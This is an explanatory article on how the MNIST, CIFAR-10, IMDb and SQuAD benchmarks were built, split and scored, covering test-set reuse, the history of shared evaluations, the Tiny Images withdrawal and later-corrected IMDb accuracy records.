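# MNIST, CIFAR-10, IMDb and SQuAD: how the four standard machine-learning benchmarks are scored, and what their scores can and cannot show

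## How a benchmark score is produced

MNIST, CIFAR-10, IMDb and SQuAD are free, public datasets on which researchers test machine-learning methods. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, IMDb contains film reviews, and SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages. Each comes with the correct answers and a fixed split into training and test examples, so that different research groups can compare their results. Thousands of papers report a score on at least one of the four. The score is usually a single percentage, whose meaning depends on how the model's builders used the data before calculating it.

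### Learning from labelled examples

All four datasets pose supervised learning problems, in which a training algorithm finds a rule for turning inputs into answers by using examples that already have answers. Each example pairs an input x, such as the pixels of an image, with a label y, such as the digit 7. The algorithm starts with a function that has many adjustable numbers, compares the function's answers with the labels, and changes the numbers to reduce the mismatch. After many rounds, the numbers are fixed. The result is a model, a function f that gives an answer f(x) for any input of the right form, labelled or not.

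A model is meant to label inputs that nobody has labelled yet. A postal service, for example, needs a machine that can read envelopes its clerks have not already read. A model's record on its own training examples is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on new inputs, and it can be worthless. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg give the extreme case of a function that stores every training input with its label, returns the stored label for those inputs, and returns 0 for everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training examples, but it would label every new MNIST image a zero and be right about one time in ten.

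### Training, validation and test sets

The usual remedy is to hold back some labelled examples. The model learns from the training set, and researchers use the test set only to score the finished model. They use a third set, the validation set (called the development set in SQuAD), to make choices that training leaves open, such as how large the model should be, how big a step the algorithm takes at each correction, and when to stop.

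MNIST has 60,000 training images and no official validation set, so someone building a digit recogniser might set aside 10,000 of those images, train twenty networks with different settings on the other 50,000, and keep the network that makes the fewest mistakes on the 10,000. The builder then runs only that network on the test images.

The selected network's validation score is probably too high, because the builder chose the network for that score and some of its lead over the others was luck. This does no harm if the test set was not used for tuning or selection. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) treat tuning and selection as part of the learning procedure, as long as both use only the training data. The test score then measures the whole procedure, including any luck in the selection.

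### Population error and test error

Two quantities need separate names. The first is the error a model would make across all the data it could ever meet from some source. Write ℓ(f(x), y) for the loss on one example, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The population error is the expected loss on an example (X, Y) drawn at random from that source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

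With the 0-or-1 loss, R(f) is simply the probability that the model gets a random new example wrong. Nobody can calculate it, since the calculation would need every example that might exist. What people can calculate is the test error, the average loss over the n examples in the test set:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. A model that gets 250 of 10,000 test images wrong has an error rate of 2.5% and an accuracy of 97.5%.

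*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for learning about the first quantity from the second. The test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

When a model f is independent of the test data, its test error is an unbiased estimate of R(f), meaning that the expected test error equals R(f). If the builder finishes f before anyone opens the test set, the chance that f gets any one randomly drawn test example wrong is R(f), by definition. The expected number of mistakes in n examples is therefore n × R(f), and dividing by n gives R(f). The error on a particular test set can still be higher or lower than R(f) by chance.

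The first step of this argument fails if the builder looks at the test set while choosing f. The choice of f then depends on which examples are in the test set, so the chance of a mistake on those examples may no longer equal R(f). Suppose a thousand models label film reviews positive or negative by tossing a fair coin, so that each has a population error of 50%. If they all label the same 100 reviews, the best will typically get about 66 right by luck alone. On the 25,000 reviews in IMDb's test set, the best would typically reach only about 51%, so a large test set reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

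Using the test set to tune a model's settings also counts as peeking. MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample* states that a valid estimate needs data the builder did not use at any point in training, including when choosing settings. Researchers have broken this rule on popular test sets for years, though *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which reusing a test set did less harm than worst-case theory predicts.

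The condition about a single distribution is easier to overlook. "Population" means whatever source the test examples are a random sample of. For MNIST, that is digits collected, scaled and centred in the way MNIST's were, so the formula does not justify extending the score to all handwriting.

There is one more ambiguity, and papers often slide over it. The formulas above describe one trained model. A research paper usually wants to make a claim about a method, and the same method produces a slightly different model each time it runs, because the order of the examples and the random starting values differ. Eve and colleagues therefore define a separate target for methods. If F is the method, D a training set of fixed size and ξ the random choices made along the way, the target is the average population error over both:

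$$R(F) = \mathbb{E}_{D,\xi}\big[R(F(D, \xi))\big]$$

Training a model once and testing it once gives only one of the many possible results behind that average. One result may be enough for a company choosing a model to deploy, but it is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

### What turns a dataset into a benchmark

A set of labelled examples becomes a benchmark when everyone agrees to use the same split and the same metric. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four parts: a learning problem, a standard dataset divided into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The leaderboard can be informal, like the one that Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept on a personal website for several years.

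*Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reproduces that list as it stood in February 1999. A linear classifier, one of the simplest methods, had an error rate of 12.0%, or 1,200 wrong images out of 10,000. The best entry, a combination of several neural networks, had 0.7%, or 70 wrong images. One small network with 300 hidden units appears three times. Its error rate was 4.7% on the plain images, 3.6% when its builders added distorted copies of the training images, and 1.6% when they straightened slanted digits first. Straightening the digits cut the errors by about two thirds without changing the size of the network. A leaderboard score therefore reflects everything the builders did, including how they prepared the data, and not only the method named beside it.

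### The speech tests of the 1980s

By about 1960, Bill Highleyman, who worked on recognising handwritten characters, had set out many of the principles of shared tests and was sending his data to other researchers by post. Shared tests became standard practice much later, through speech recognition and largely for financial reasons.

In the mid-1980s American funding agencies were wary of artificial intelligence because it had delivered less than it promised. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, addressed this concern by judging his programme on how well systems recognised shared speech data, which he enlisted the government's standards bureau, now called NIST, to prepare. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) say that no other sort of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Evaluation had been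 rare in the late 1970s, when Church was a graduate student.

*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) records the rules for the first round. Texas Instruments had recorded people reading sentences from a naval planning task. About half of the recordings were for training, and the rest were divided into a "development test" set and an "evaluation test" set. The plan was for 1,200 test sentences in each of two categories, one for systems adapted to a particular speaker and one for systems meant to work with any speaker. In January 1987 the participants decided this was more than they needed, given the processing time, and cut each test to 100 sentences. Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN received the material in the last week of February, for a meeting in March.

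Much of the procedure resembles current practice. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and neither added nor dropped one. Percentages were calculated over all input sentences, so a system could not improve its score by declining the hard ones. Reference and output were both in capitals with no final punctuation, so differences in case or final punctuation did not count as errors. SQuAD's scoring also ignores such differences.

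The first round did not fully separate test material from training. Pallett's rules barred laboratories from running the test material repeatedly to improve their results, but allowed exceptions for demonstrating different grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett conceded that extensive use of this sort "constitutes training on test material". Some of the grammars also already fitted the full list of sentences from which the test sentences were drawn.

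At that first meeting each laboratory could also use its own scoring software. By 1989 the tests had a uniform scoring procedure and a program to carry it out (Pallett, 1989), and they had run again in October 1987, June 1988 and February 1989. *Datasets* quotes Church recalling that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. Testing that often helps researchers make progress, but it also turns the test set into a validation set.

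### The four datasets

The table gives the standard form of each dataset. For SQuAD that means version 1.1.

| Dataset | Year | Input | Required output | Training / validation / test examples | Metric | Test answers public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | Greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 × 28 pixels | One of ten digits | 60,000 / none / 10,000 | Accuracy or error rate | Yes |
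| CIFAR-10 | 2009 | Colour photograph, 32 × 32 pixels | One of ten classes, such as frog, truck or ship | 50,000 / none / 10,000 | Accuracy or error rate | Yes |
| IMDb | 2011 | Text of a film review | Positive or negative | 25,000 / none / 25,000 | Accuracy | Yes |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2016 | A question and a Wikipedia passage | The words in the passage that answer the question | 87,599 / 10,570 / about 9,500 | Exact match and F1 | No (development answers are public) |

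SQuAD uses two metrics because an answer of several words can be partly right. Exact match is the percentage of predicted answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for words that the predicted and reference answers share.

Datasets like these spread so widely largely because they are convenient. David Aha began distributing a collection of small datasets from the University of California, Irvine, over the internet in 1987, and researchers took it up quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. *Datasets* adds trust as a reason, since an author who uses a well-known dataset can't easily be accused of inventing data to suit the method or of hunting for a dataset that flatters it. A ready-made split also spares users most of the hard decisions, and they can try an idea without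 knowing anything about postal sorting or film criticism. Because the datasets are small, each trial takes little computing. Moritz Hardt, in a 2025 essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how model builders tried out designs on CIFAR-10 and then scaled the promising ones up to ImageNet, a far larger image collection. Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results. He also observes that the field put its test sets on the internet, although statistical theory called for keeping them locked away.

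### Questions to ask of a reported score

- Which examples produced it? A SQuAD figure may come from the hidden test set or from the public development set, and the builders may have used the latter to choose their settings. It also matters whether the model had to answer every example.
- Which metric is it? Exact match and F1 are both percentages, and F1 is never the lower of the two.
- What data did the builders use to choose the settings and to decide when to stop training? If a paper on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or IMDb mentions no validation set, the test set may well have done that job.
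- What did the model learn from besides the official training set? With a model trained on large parts of the web, outsiders often cannot tell whether the test examples were in there too.
- Does the number come from one training run, the best of several, or an average? If it is an average, how far apart were the runs?
- What else differed between the new method and the one it beat? Straightened digits alone took one 1999 network from 4.7% error to 1.6%.
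- From what source are the test examples a sample, and is that the source the paper's claim is about?

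## MNIST and CIFAR-10: images, labels, splits and accuracy

The MNIST images show digits that two groups of Americans wrote on forms around 1990, while the CIFAR-10 images come from search engine results for a few hundred English nouns.

### How MNIST mixed two groups of writers

MNIST's digits come from NIST, the American standards bureau, which had collected handwriting to test machines for reading census forms. NIST published a training set written by about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students, whose digits were much harder to read. A system trained on the employees' digits could misread fewer than 1% of other employees' digits but about 10% of the students'.

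With that split, a bad score could mean that a method learned poorly, or only that the test digits came from a different kind of writer than the training digits. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the web page where LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the data, argues that a learning experiment's result should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. They therefore mixed NIST's two sets to make MNIST, in which the M stands for "modified".

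NIST had scrambled the order of the students' digits but had recorded who wrote each one. MNIST's creators used these records to put the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, giving each set nearly 30,000 digits. They then added employees' digits to bring each set to 60,000, starting from number 0 in NIST's sequence for the training set and from number 35,000 for the test set. No writer appears in both sets. If one did, a model could score higher by having already seen that writer's digits, because people tend to write a digit the same way each time.

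MNIST's creators released only 10,000 of the 60,000 test digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019) suggest in *Cold Case* that the full set may have been annoyingly slow to process on the computers of the time. This is a guess, but Bottou was well placed to make it because he joined the project in the summer of 1994, shortly after the others had finished the dataset. The remaining 50,000 digits were lost until Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from NIST's originals and used them to check whether years of reuse had made MNIST's test set unreliable.

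### From a scan to 784 numbers

NIST's images are 128 × 128 pixels, each either black or white. MNIST's creators shrank every digit to fit a box of 20 × 20 pixels and kept its proportions. Each new pixel covers several old ones and takes a grey level that reflects how much ink they contain. The creators then placed the small image in a field of 28 × 28 pixels so that the digit's centre of mass fell in the middle. If p with subscripts i and j is the amount of ink in row i and column j, the centre of mass lies at row r and column c, where

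$$r = \frac{\sum_{i,j} i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}}, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_{i,j} j\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}}$$

The result is 784 whole numbers between 0 and 255 (full ink).

These steps make the task easier, since a model no longer has to cope with digits of different sizes in different places. The way the digits are centred also affects scores. LeCun and colleagues report that some methods make fewer mistakes when digits are centred by their outer edges instead of their centre of mass, and they ask anyone who centres digits by their edges to say so in print. One such method is k-nearest neighbours, which labels an image by a vote among the k training images most similar to it.

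### What the reconstruction found

The published description left out how the creators cropped the scans and rounded the positions. Bottou knew of some old code that had done the shrinking, which gave the reconstruction a starting point. Yadav and Bottou produced a trial version of the training set, paired its images with MNIST's, studied the pairs that matched worst and corrected the procedure. They went through five versions. In the final one, no pixel differs from the original by more than 3 on the 255-point scale, except in 147 training images that are shifted by one pixel. The same kind of network had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test images and 0.81% on the rebuilt ones.

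The pairing also identified the writer of nearly every digit. The table gives the make-up of the two public sets. The number of employees in the training set is an estimate based on the roughly 107 digits each wrote.

| Set | Students' digits | Employees' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Training (60,000) | 29,050, by 250 students | 30,950, by almost 300 employees |
| Test (10,000) | 5,001, drawn from 250 students | 4,999, by 48 employees |

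The students' digits come first in the MNIST test file. The creators' page gives the opposite order and describes the first 5,000 images as cleaner, but Yadav and Bottou traced the images one by one, so their order is more reliable. Testing on only the first 1,000 images to save time therefore uses only students' digits and is likely to give a higher error rate than testing on the full set.

The employees' half is so clean that it adds little to the total error. Suppose a model gets 50 of the 10,000 images wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. If nearly all of those mistakes are on students' digits, its error rate on that half is close to 1%. Forty-eight employees would ordinarily be too small a sample to rely on, but the small number matters less because models make so few mistakes on their writing.

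Because of a rounding mistake in the last step of preparing MNIST's images, the average digit's centre of mass is half a pixel away from the middle of the image. Models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the standard test set, so new handwriting added to MNIST should have the same offset.

An MNIST score measures how often a model correctly names a single digit that has already been cut out, scaled and centred. It doesn't measure whether the model can find the digits on an envelope, separate two that touch, read letters, or recognise that a mark is not a digit. The score is also per digit, so a model that gets 0.5% of digits wrong will misread about 2.5% of five-digit postcodes if its mistakes are independent.

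### From web searches to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 began as a by-product of *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009), which tested whether a neural network could learn useful visual features from millions of unlabelled photographs. The photographs came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University had built by searching several search engines for the concrete nouns in WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They kept up to about 3,000 results for each noun and shrank every picture to 32 × 32 pixels. Each picture's only label was the noun used to find it, and Krizhevsky considered these labels extremely unreliable.

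To test whether the features helped with recognising objects, Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made a smaller dataset with reliable labels. It is named after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded it. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

They paid students to do the sorting. Each student received one class and looked through all the pictures found with the class name or with a narrower WordNet term, which for "ship" included cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate. The narrower terms were necessary because a single noun supplied about 3,000 pictures at most, and each class needed 6,000 good ones. The students did not choose between ten labels. They only accepted or rejected each picture, under these rules:

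- The class name should be a likely answer to the question of what the picture shows.
- There should be one prominent object of the class, and no second one.
- Line drawings and cartoons are out.
- Odd viewpoints, cluttered backgrounds and partly hidden objects are fine, as long as the object is still recognisable.

The instruction sheet told students that wrongly accepting a picture was worse than wrongly rejecting one. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no reason to hurry. The researchers checked every label afterwards.

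The next step was to remove duplicates. A 32 × 32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. The researchers measured the distance between two pictures a and b as

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{3072} (a_k - b_k)^2}$$

and treated pairs below a certain distance as duplicates. They set the threshold high enough to catch copies that someone had saved again with slightly different compression. It still let many near-duplicates through, which *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) set out to remove. Finally, the researchers picked 5,000 pictures of each class at random for the training set and left 1,000 of each for the test set.

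Because CIFAR-10's ten classes are the same size, a model's accuracy is the average of its accuracies on each class. A model that classifies nine classes perfectly but recognises only 70% of cats therefore scores 97%. The early models in Krizhevsky's report often labelled cats as dogs but rarely labelled animals as vehicles, though they occasionally labelled a bird as an airplane.

### What the classes contain

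The pictures in each CIFAR-10 class are less varied than the class name suggests. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) traced every picture to its original search term, using the exact copy of each in Tiny Images. The 25 most common terms in each class account for more than 95% of the dataset. The table gives the three most common terms in six classes, with each term's share of its class.

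| Class | Commonest search terms |
|---|---|
| Airplane | stealth bomber 9.2%, airbus 8.9%, stealth fighter 8.0% |
| Automobile | coupe 12.6%, convertible 11.8%, station wagon 9.8% |
| Bird | cassowary 8.5%, bird 8.4%, wagtail 7.4% |
| Cat | tabby cat 17.8%, tabby 15.2%, domestic cat 13.3% |
| Dog | pekingese 12.2%, maltese 9.3%, puppy 8.7% |
| Horse | arabian 11.2%, lipizzan 10.2%, broodmare 9.7% |

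About one in six of CIFAR-10's airplane images came from a search for stealth bombers or stealth fighters. Roughly 35% of the bird images came from searches for flightless birds, such as cassowaries, ostriches, emus and rheas.

The way WordNet lists words probably explains part of this. Every synonym was a separate search, so an animal with several names could contribute several batches of pictures. Ostriches appear under both their English and Latin names. Pekingese dogs appear as "pekingese", "pekinese" and "peke", which together supplied about 22% of the dogs. The shares therefore have little to do with how common things are in the world. They're also only a guide to what the pictures show, because the students checked whether a picture showed an airplane, but not whether the airplane was a stealth bomber.

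A CIFAR-10 score measures how often a model picks the right one of ten names for a very small photograph that people have already judged to be a clear example. The task is harder than MNIST in one respect, since the objects appear at no standard size or angle, as *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) points out. But the students' rules removed most of the ambiguous cases, and the dataset's creators excluded pickup trucks from both "automobile" and "truck" to keep the two classes apart. The benchmark does not test whether a model can locate an object, handle a scene with several objects, or recognise that a picture belongs to none of the ten classes.

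### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In June 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane published *Large image datasets*, an audit of several image collections. They found that Tiny Images used racist and misogynistic slurs as category names. The slurs were among the WordNet nouns that the collection's creators had searched for automatically. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports nearly 2,000 pictures under one racial slur, and others under labels such as "child molester". *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that the collection also contained pornographic pictures that their subjects had not agreed to.

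The creators, Antonio Torralba and Bill Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University, took the collection offline within days. According to their statement in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020), they did not try to clean it because even a manual search could not guarantee removing every offensive picture. There were 80 million pictures, many too small for a person to make out easily. They apologised and asked everyone to stop using the collection and delete their copies.

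They did not mention CIFAR-10 in the statement, and researchers went on using it. There is a reasonable case for treating the two datasets differently, because CIFAR-10's labels are ten ordinary names of animals and vehicles, people looked at every picture before it was included, and 60,000 pictures are few enough to inspect again. The objection about consent is harder to dismiss. Prabhu and Birhane stressed that the people in such collections had never agreed to appear, and CIFAR-10's pictures came from the same web searches, though few of them have a person as their subject. The UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page still lists the dataset, with a warning that pictures from the web may contain sensitive information and a note that Tiny Images was retracted for this reason.

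CIFAR-10 may also have stayed in use because nobody was responsible for retiring it. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) wrote that machine-learning researchers had largely overlooked how to retire a dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) still found no standard process, and noted that retired datasets often still appear in peer-reviewed papers.

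The withdrawal of Tiny Images also made CIFAR-10 scores harder to check. In 2018 Recht and colleagues built a second CIFAR-10 test set by drawing new pictures from Tiny Images, using the same search terms. Nobody can now repeat that without using a collection whose creators have asked people to delete it.

### Making a validation set

Neither dataset comes with a validation set, so model builders take one from the training images, commonly 5,000 or 10,000. How they choose these images affects how well the validation score predicts the test score.

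The simplest way to make a validation set for MNIST is to set aside the last 10,000 training images, but these are somewhat easier than the test set. Students wrote only 4,050 of them, compared with half of the test set, because the training file alternates between students' and employees' digits for its first 58,100 images and ends with 1,900 by employees. Choosing images at random brings the students' share close to half but puts digits by the same person in both the training and validation sets. The official test set shares no writers with the training set, so a random validation set will probably give a slightly inflated score.

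Yadav and Bottou recovered records of who wrote each digit, which make a better split possible. Holding out all the digits by about 45 students and 45 employees yields roughly 10,000 images, with the same proportions of students' and employees' digits as the test set and no writers in common with the remaining training images. Yadav and Bottou also advise shuffling the training images, because networks learn from small batches and, in the file's order, a single employee often wrote half of a batch.

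CIFAR-10's training images come in five files of 10,000. According to Krizhevsky's page for the dataset, some files contain more pictures of one class than of another, so it is better to set aside the same number of images from each class than to set aside one whole file.

Recht and colleagues provide some evidence that such a split is representative. They divided the training set into five parts with equal numbers from each class. They held out one part at a time and trained three kinds of network on the other four parts plus the official test set, which kept the number of training pictures at 50,000. One network, a Wide ResNet, scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the five held-out parts, against 95.9% on the official test set. The other two differed by at most about one percentage point. So the official test pictures are about as hard as the training pictures, and a builder can use a balanced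 fifth of the training set in their place while choosing settings. In ordinary use, the test set stays out of training. Once the settings are fixed, the builder can train again on all 50,000 training pictures before running the test.

### Accuracy on MNIST

The LeCun, Cortes and Burges page lists results from 1998 to 2012. The best 1998 result had an error rate of 0.7%. Much of the later progress came from making better use of the same 60,000 training images. In 2003 Patrice Simard and colleagues trained a network with 800 hidden units and got an error rate of 1.6%. When they added copies of the training digits with slightly bent strokes, the rate fell to 0.7%. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, reached 0.4% with the same kind of copies. In 2012 a committee of 35 convolutional networks got 0.23%, or 23 misclassified test images.

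The lowest reported error rate on MNIST is now 0.09%, or nine of the 10,000 test images, from a combination of three networks. At that level, a few wrong labels in the test set could account for much of the remaining error. Ordinary modern networks have higher error rates than these combinations. Yadav and Bottou trained a ResNet-18, a standard design for photographs, without adding distorted copies of the training images and measured an error rate of 0.41%. This is about the same as the rate for Simard's 2003 network, which was trained with distorted copies.

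The list also shows that results for the same named method can differ. K-nearest neighbours appears twice with the same distance measure and no preprocessing, once with an error rate of 5.0% and once with 3.09%. Yadav and Bottou got 2.95% with k set to 3. Details left out of a one-line entry can evidently change the number of wrong images by about 200.

These distorted copies all come from the official training images, so they do not count as extra data. Adding other NIST digits counts as using extra data and risks training on test images, because MNIST's test images come from the same NIST collections, and a larger set such as EMNIST, which draws on all of those collections, may contain them.

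### Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without extra data

Extra data has been an issue on CIFAR-10 since the first paper, Krizhevsky's 2009 report. Its best network learned features from 2 million unlabelled Tiny Images before training on any labels. The report gives accuracies only in a chart, so the record usually starts with a network that Krizhevsky described in 2010, which had an error rate of 21.1%. The table lists error rates from that network onward.

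| Year | Model | Data used in training | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Convolutional deep belief network | CIFAR-10 and unlabelled Tiny Images | 21.1% |
| 2013 | Maxout network | CIFAR-10 only | 9.4% |
| 2016 | Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 only | 4.0% |
| 2018 | AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 only | 1.5% |
| 2018 | GPipe | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | 1.0% |
| 2021 | Vision Transformer | CIFAR-10 and a much larger image collection | 0.5% |

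As with MNIST, builders can add altered copies of the training pictures to the training set. The baseline network on Krizhevsky's page had an error rate of 18% without such copies and 11% with them. Cutout, a later technique, hides a random square of each training picture so that the network cannot rely on a single detail. In the tests by Recht and colleagues, it raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on the original test set from 95.9% to 97.0%. AutoAugment searches automatically for the most useful combination of alterations. Its accuracy of about 98.5% is still close to the best anyone has reached using only the 50,000 training pictures.

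The results above 99% depend on pretraining, in which a network is first trained on a much larger collection of labelled pictures and then trained a little more on CIFAR-10. The Vision Transformer made about 50 mistakes on the 10,000 test pictures, against about 150 for AutoAugment, and the best scores since then are only a fraction of a percentage point higher. The Vision Transformer had also learned from millions of other photographs, so the whole difference can't be credited to the design of the network. A fair comparison of two methods trains both on the same pictures. Someone who only wants the most accurate model has no reason to avoid pretraining, but needs to know whether the larger collection, which may also come from the web, contained any of the test pictures.

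## IMDb and SQuAD: texts, labels, splits and scoring

IMDb's labels come from the star ratings that reviewers had already given the films, so they cost the dataset's creators almost nothing. SQuAD's creators paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions and mark the answers in the text. A model's answer on IMDb is either right or wrong, but its answer on SQuAD is a string of words that can be right in substance without matching the recorded answer.

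### Film reviews and their stars

Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) introduced IMDb in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. They took 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database, a website where people rate films from 1 to 10 stars, and put half in a training set and half in a test set. They also supplied another 50,000 reviews without labels, for methods that can learn from text alone.

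The notes that come with the data, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, define a review with 4 stars or fewer as negative and one with 7 or more as positive. Neither labelled set contains reviews with 5 or 6 stars, though the unlabelled set covers every rating. Positive and negative reviews are equally common, so random guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

The IMDb test set leaves out 5- and 6-star reviews, which makes the task easier because those reviews often mix praise with complaints. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* page calls the reviews "highly polar". An accuracy of 95% therefore doesn't show how well a model would classify lukewarm reviews.

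IMDb's labels are based on the reviewer's star rating, which does not always match what a reader would conclude from the text. *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Mesnil, Mikolov and colleagues, 2014) includes a review labelled negative in which the reviewer considers giving the film 2/10, warms to the music and settles on 5/10. Since negative labels are given only to reviews with 4 stars or fewer, the reviewer must have chosen a lower rating on the website. Such mismatches may explain some of IMDb's disputed labels. Reviews that state a rating can also make the task trivial, since a model only has to find the number.

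Maas and colleagues allowed at most 30 reviews of any one film, because reviews of the same film tend to have similar ratings. Each labelled set must therefore cover at least 834 films. No film appears in both the training and test sets. If the training set contained 25 negative reviews of a film and the test set contained five more, a model could learn to associate the hero's name with negative reviews and classify those five correctly from the name alone. MNIST's creators kept writers separate for a similar reason. Actors and directors can still appear in both sets, because they work on many films, so a model can gain a little from learning whose films reviewers usually dislike.

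### Choices that change an IMDb score

IMDb has no official validation set. Holding out all the reviews of some films, about 5,000 reviews, is better than picking reviews at random, for the same reason that MNIST's validation digits should come from separate writers. Each review comes with a link to its film's page, so the reviews can be grouped by film.

A careless split can do more damage. The dataset keeps positive and negative reviews in separate folders, so if a program reads one folder after the other and splits off the last 5,000 reviews, they will all have the same label. The file names also contain the star ratings (200_8.txt holds a review with 8 stars), so they must stay out of the model's input.

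After choosing a model's settings, some researchers retrain it on all 25,000 labelled training reviews, while others keep the version trained on 20,000. Papers should report which approach they used, because a quarter more labelled text gives a model an advantage unrelated to its design.

The unlabelled reviews give a larger advantage. Using them is legitimate because they are part of the dataset, but it triples the number of reviews a method can learn from. The dataset's notes guarantee separate films only for the training and test sets, so some unlabelled reviews may discuss films that are also in the test set.

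Methods that count words can use a whole review, but some neural networks accept only a limited amount of text. RoBERTa, a widely used language model from 2019, takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Builders usually cut longer reviews to fit. Reviewers often save their verdict for the end, as the one who settled on 5/10 did, so keeping only the beginning can remove the most useful sentence. A paper that reports an IMDb score should therefore give the length limit and say which part of longer reviews was kept.

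### Accuracy on IMDb

Maas and colleagues reached an accuracy of 88.89% in 2011, according to the tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery. Methods that do little more than count words soon did better. One of the best, which Sida Wang and Christopher Manning published in 2012, gives each word a weight that depends on where it occurs more often:

$$r_j = \log \frac{\text{average count of word } j \text{ in positive reviews}}{\text{average count of word } j \text{ in negative reviews}}$$

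If "boring" occurs five times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones, its weight is log(1/5), or about −1.6. The method represents a review by the weights of the words it contains, and a linear classifier learns how to add them up. Mesnil and colleagues got 88.61% accuracy with single words. Adding pairs of neighbouring words raised this to 91.56%, or about 740 more reviews classified correctly out of 25,000. Pairs help because they preserve a little word order, so the classifier can distinguish "not good" from "good". Adding triples raised accuracy by only another 0.3 points.

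Mesnil and colleagues also tried a different approach. They trained one language model on the positive reviews and another on the negative ones, then compared how probable each model made a new review x:

$$r = \frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)} \times \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})}$$

A review counts as positive if r is greater than 1. The second fraction equals 1 on IMDb because the classes are the same size. These models reached only about 86.5%, but they made somewhat different mistakes from the word-counting method. Combining the two approaches with a third, which turns each review into a short list of numbers, gave 92.57%. The researchers chose each method's weight on a validation set.

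Two of the best-known IMDb records turned out to be wrong. One came from *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014), by Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov, which reported an error rate of 7.42%, or 92.58% accuracy. Its method learned to turn reviews into lists of numbers from 75,000 reviews, 50,000 of them unlabelled. Mesnil and colleagues, who included Mikolov, got only 88.73% accuracy with their own version. They could reproduce the higher figure only when they left the data unshuffled, and they called that result invalid. The unshuffled data probably listed all the reviews with one label first, so a method learning from them in that order could have picked up traces of each review's position, which would reveal its label.

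A 2019 paper reported the other record, 97.42%, for a fairly simple method trained only on IMDb. Much larger language models failed to beat it for three years. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) traced the result to an evaluation error and corrected it to 93.68%, a difference of 935 test reviews. In the same paper, RoBERTa reached 95.79% after training on 20,000 labelled reviews, with the other 5,000 used for validation.

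| Year | Method | Reported accuracy | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Word vectors | 88.89% | |
| 2012 | Weighted words and word pairs | 91.22% | |
| 2014 | Lists of numbers for whole reviews | 92.58% | 88.73% when shuffled |
| 2014 | Combination of three methods | 92.57% | |
| 2019 | Document vectors and weighted words | 97.42% | 93.68% |
| 2022 | RoBERTa | 95.79% | |

Both errors made a score look better, and researchers have less reason to look for a bug when the result is good. When a simple method beats much larger models on IMDb, researchers should check the evaluation code before trying to explain the result by the method.

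Current language models can label a review as positive or negative when asked, without any training on IMDb. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison on 26 datasets in which language models did satisfactorily on simple sentiment tasks but fell behind smaller, specially trained models on complex ones. It also cites a test in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 matched specially trained models and sometimes beat them. All three are several generations old, so current models may well do better.

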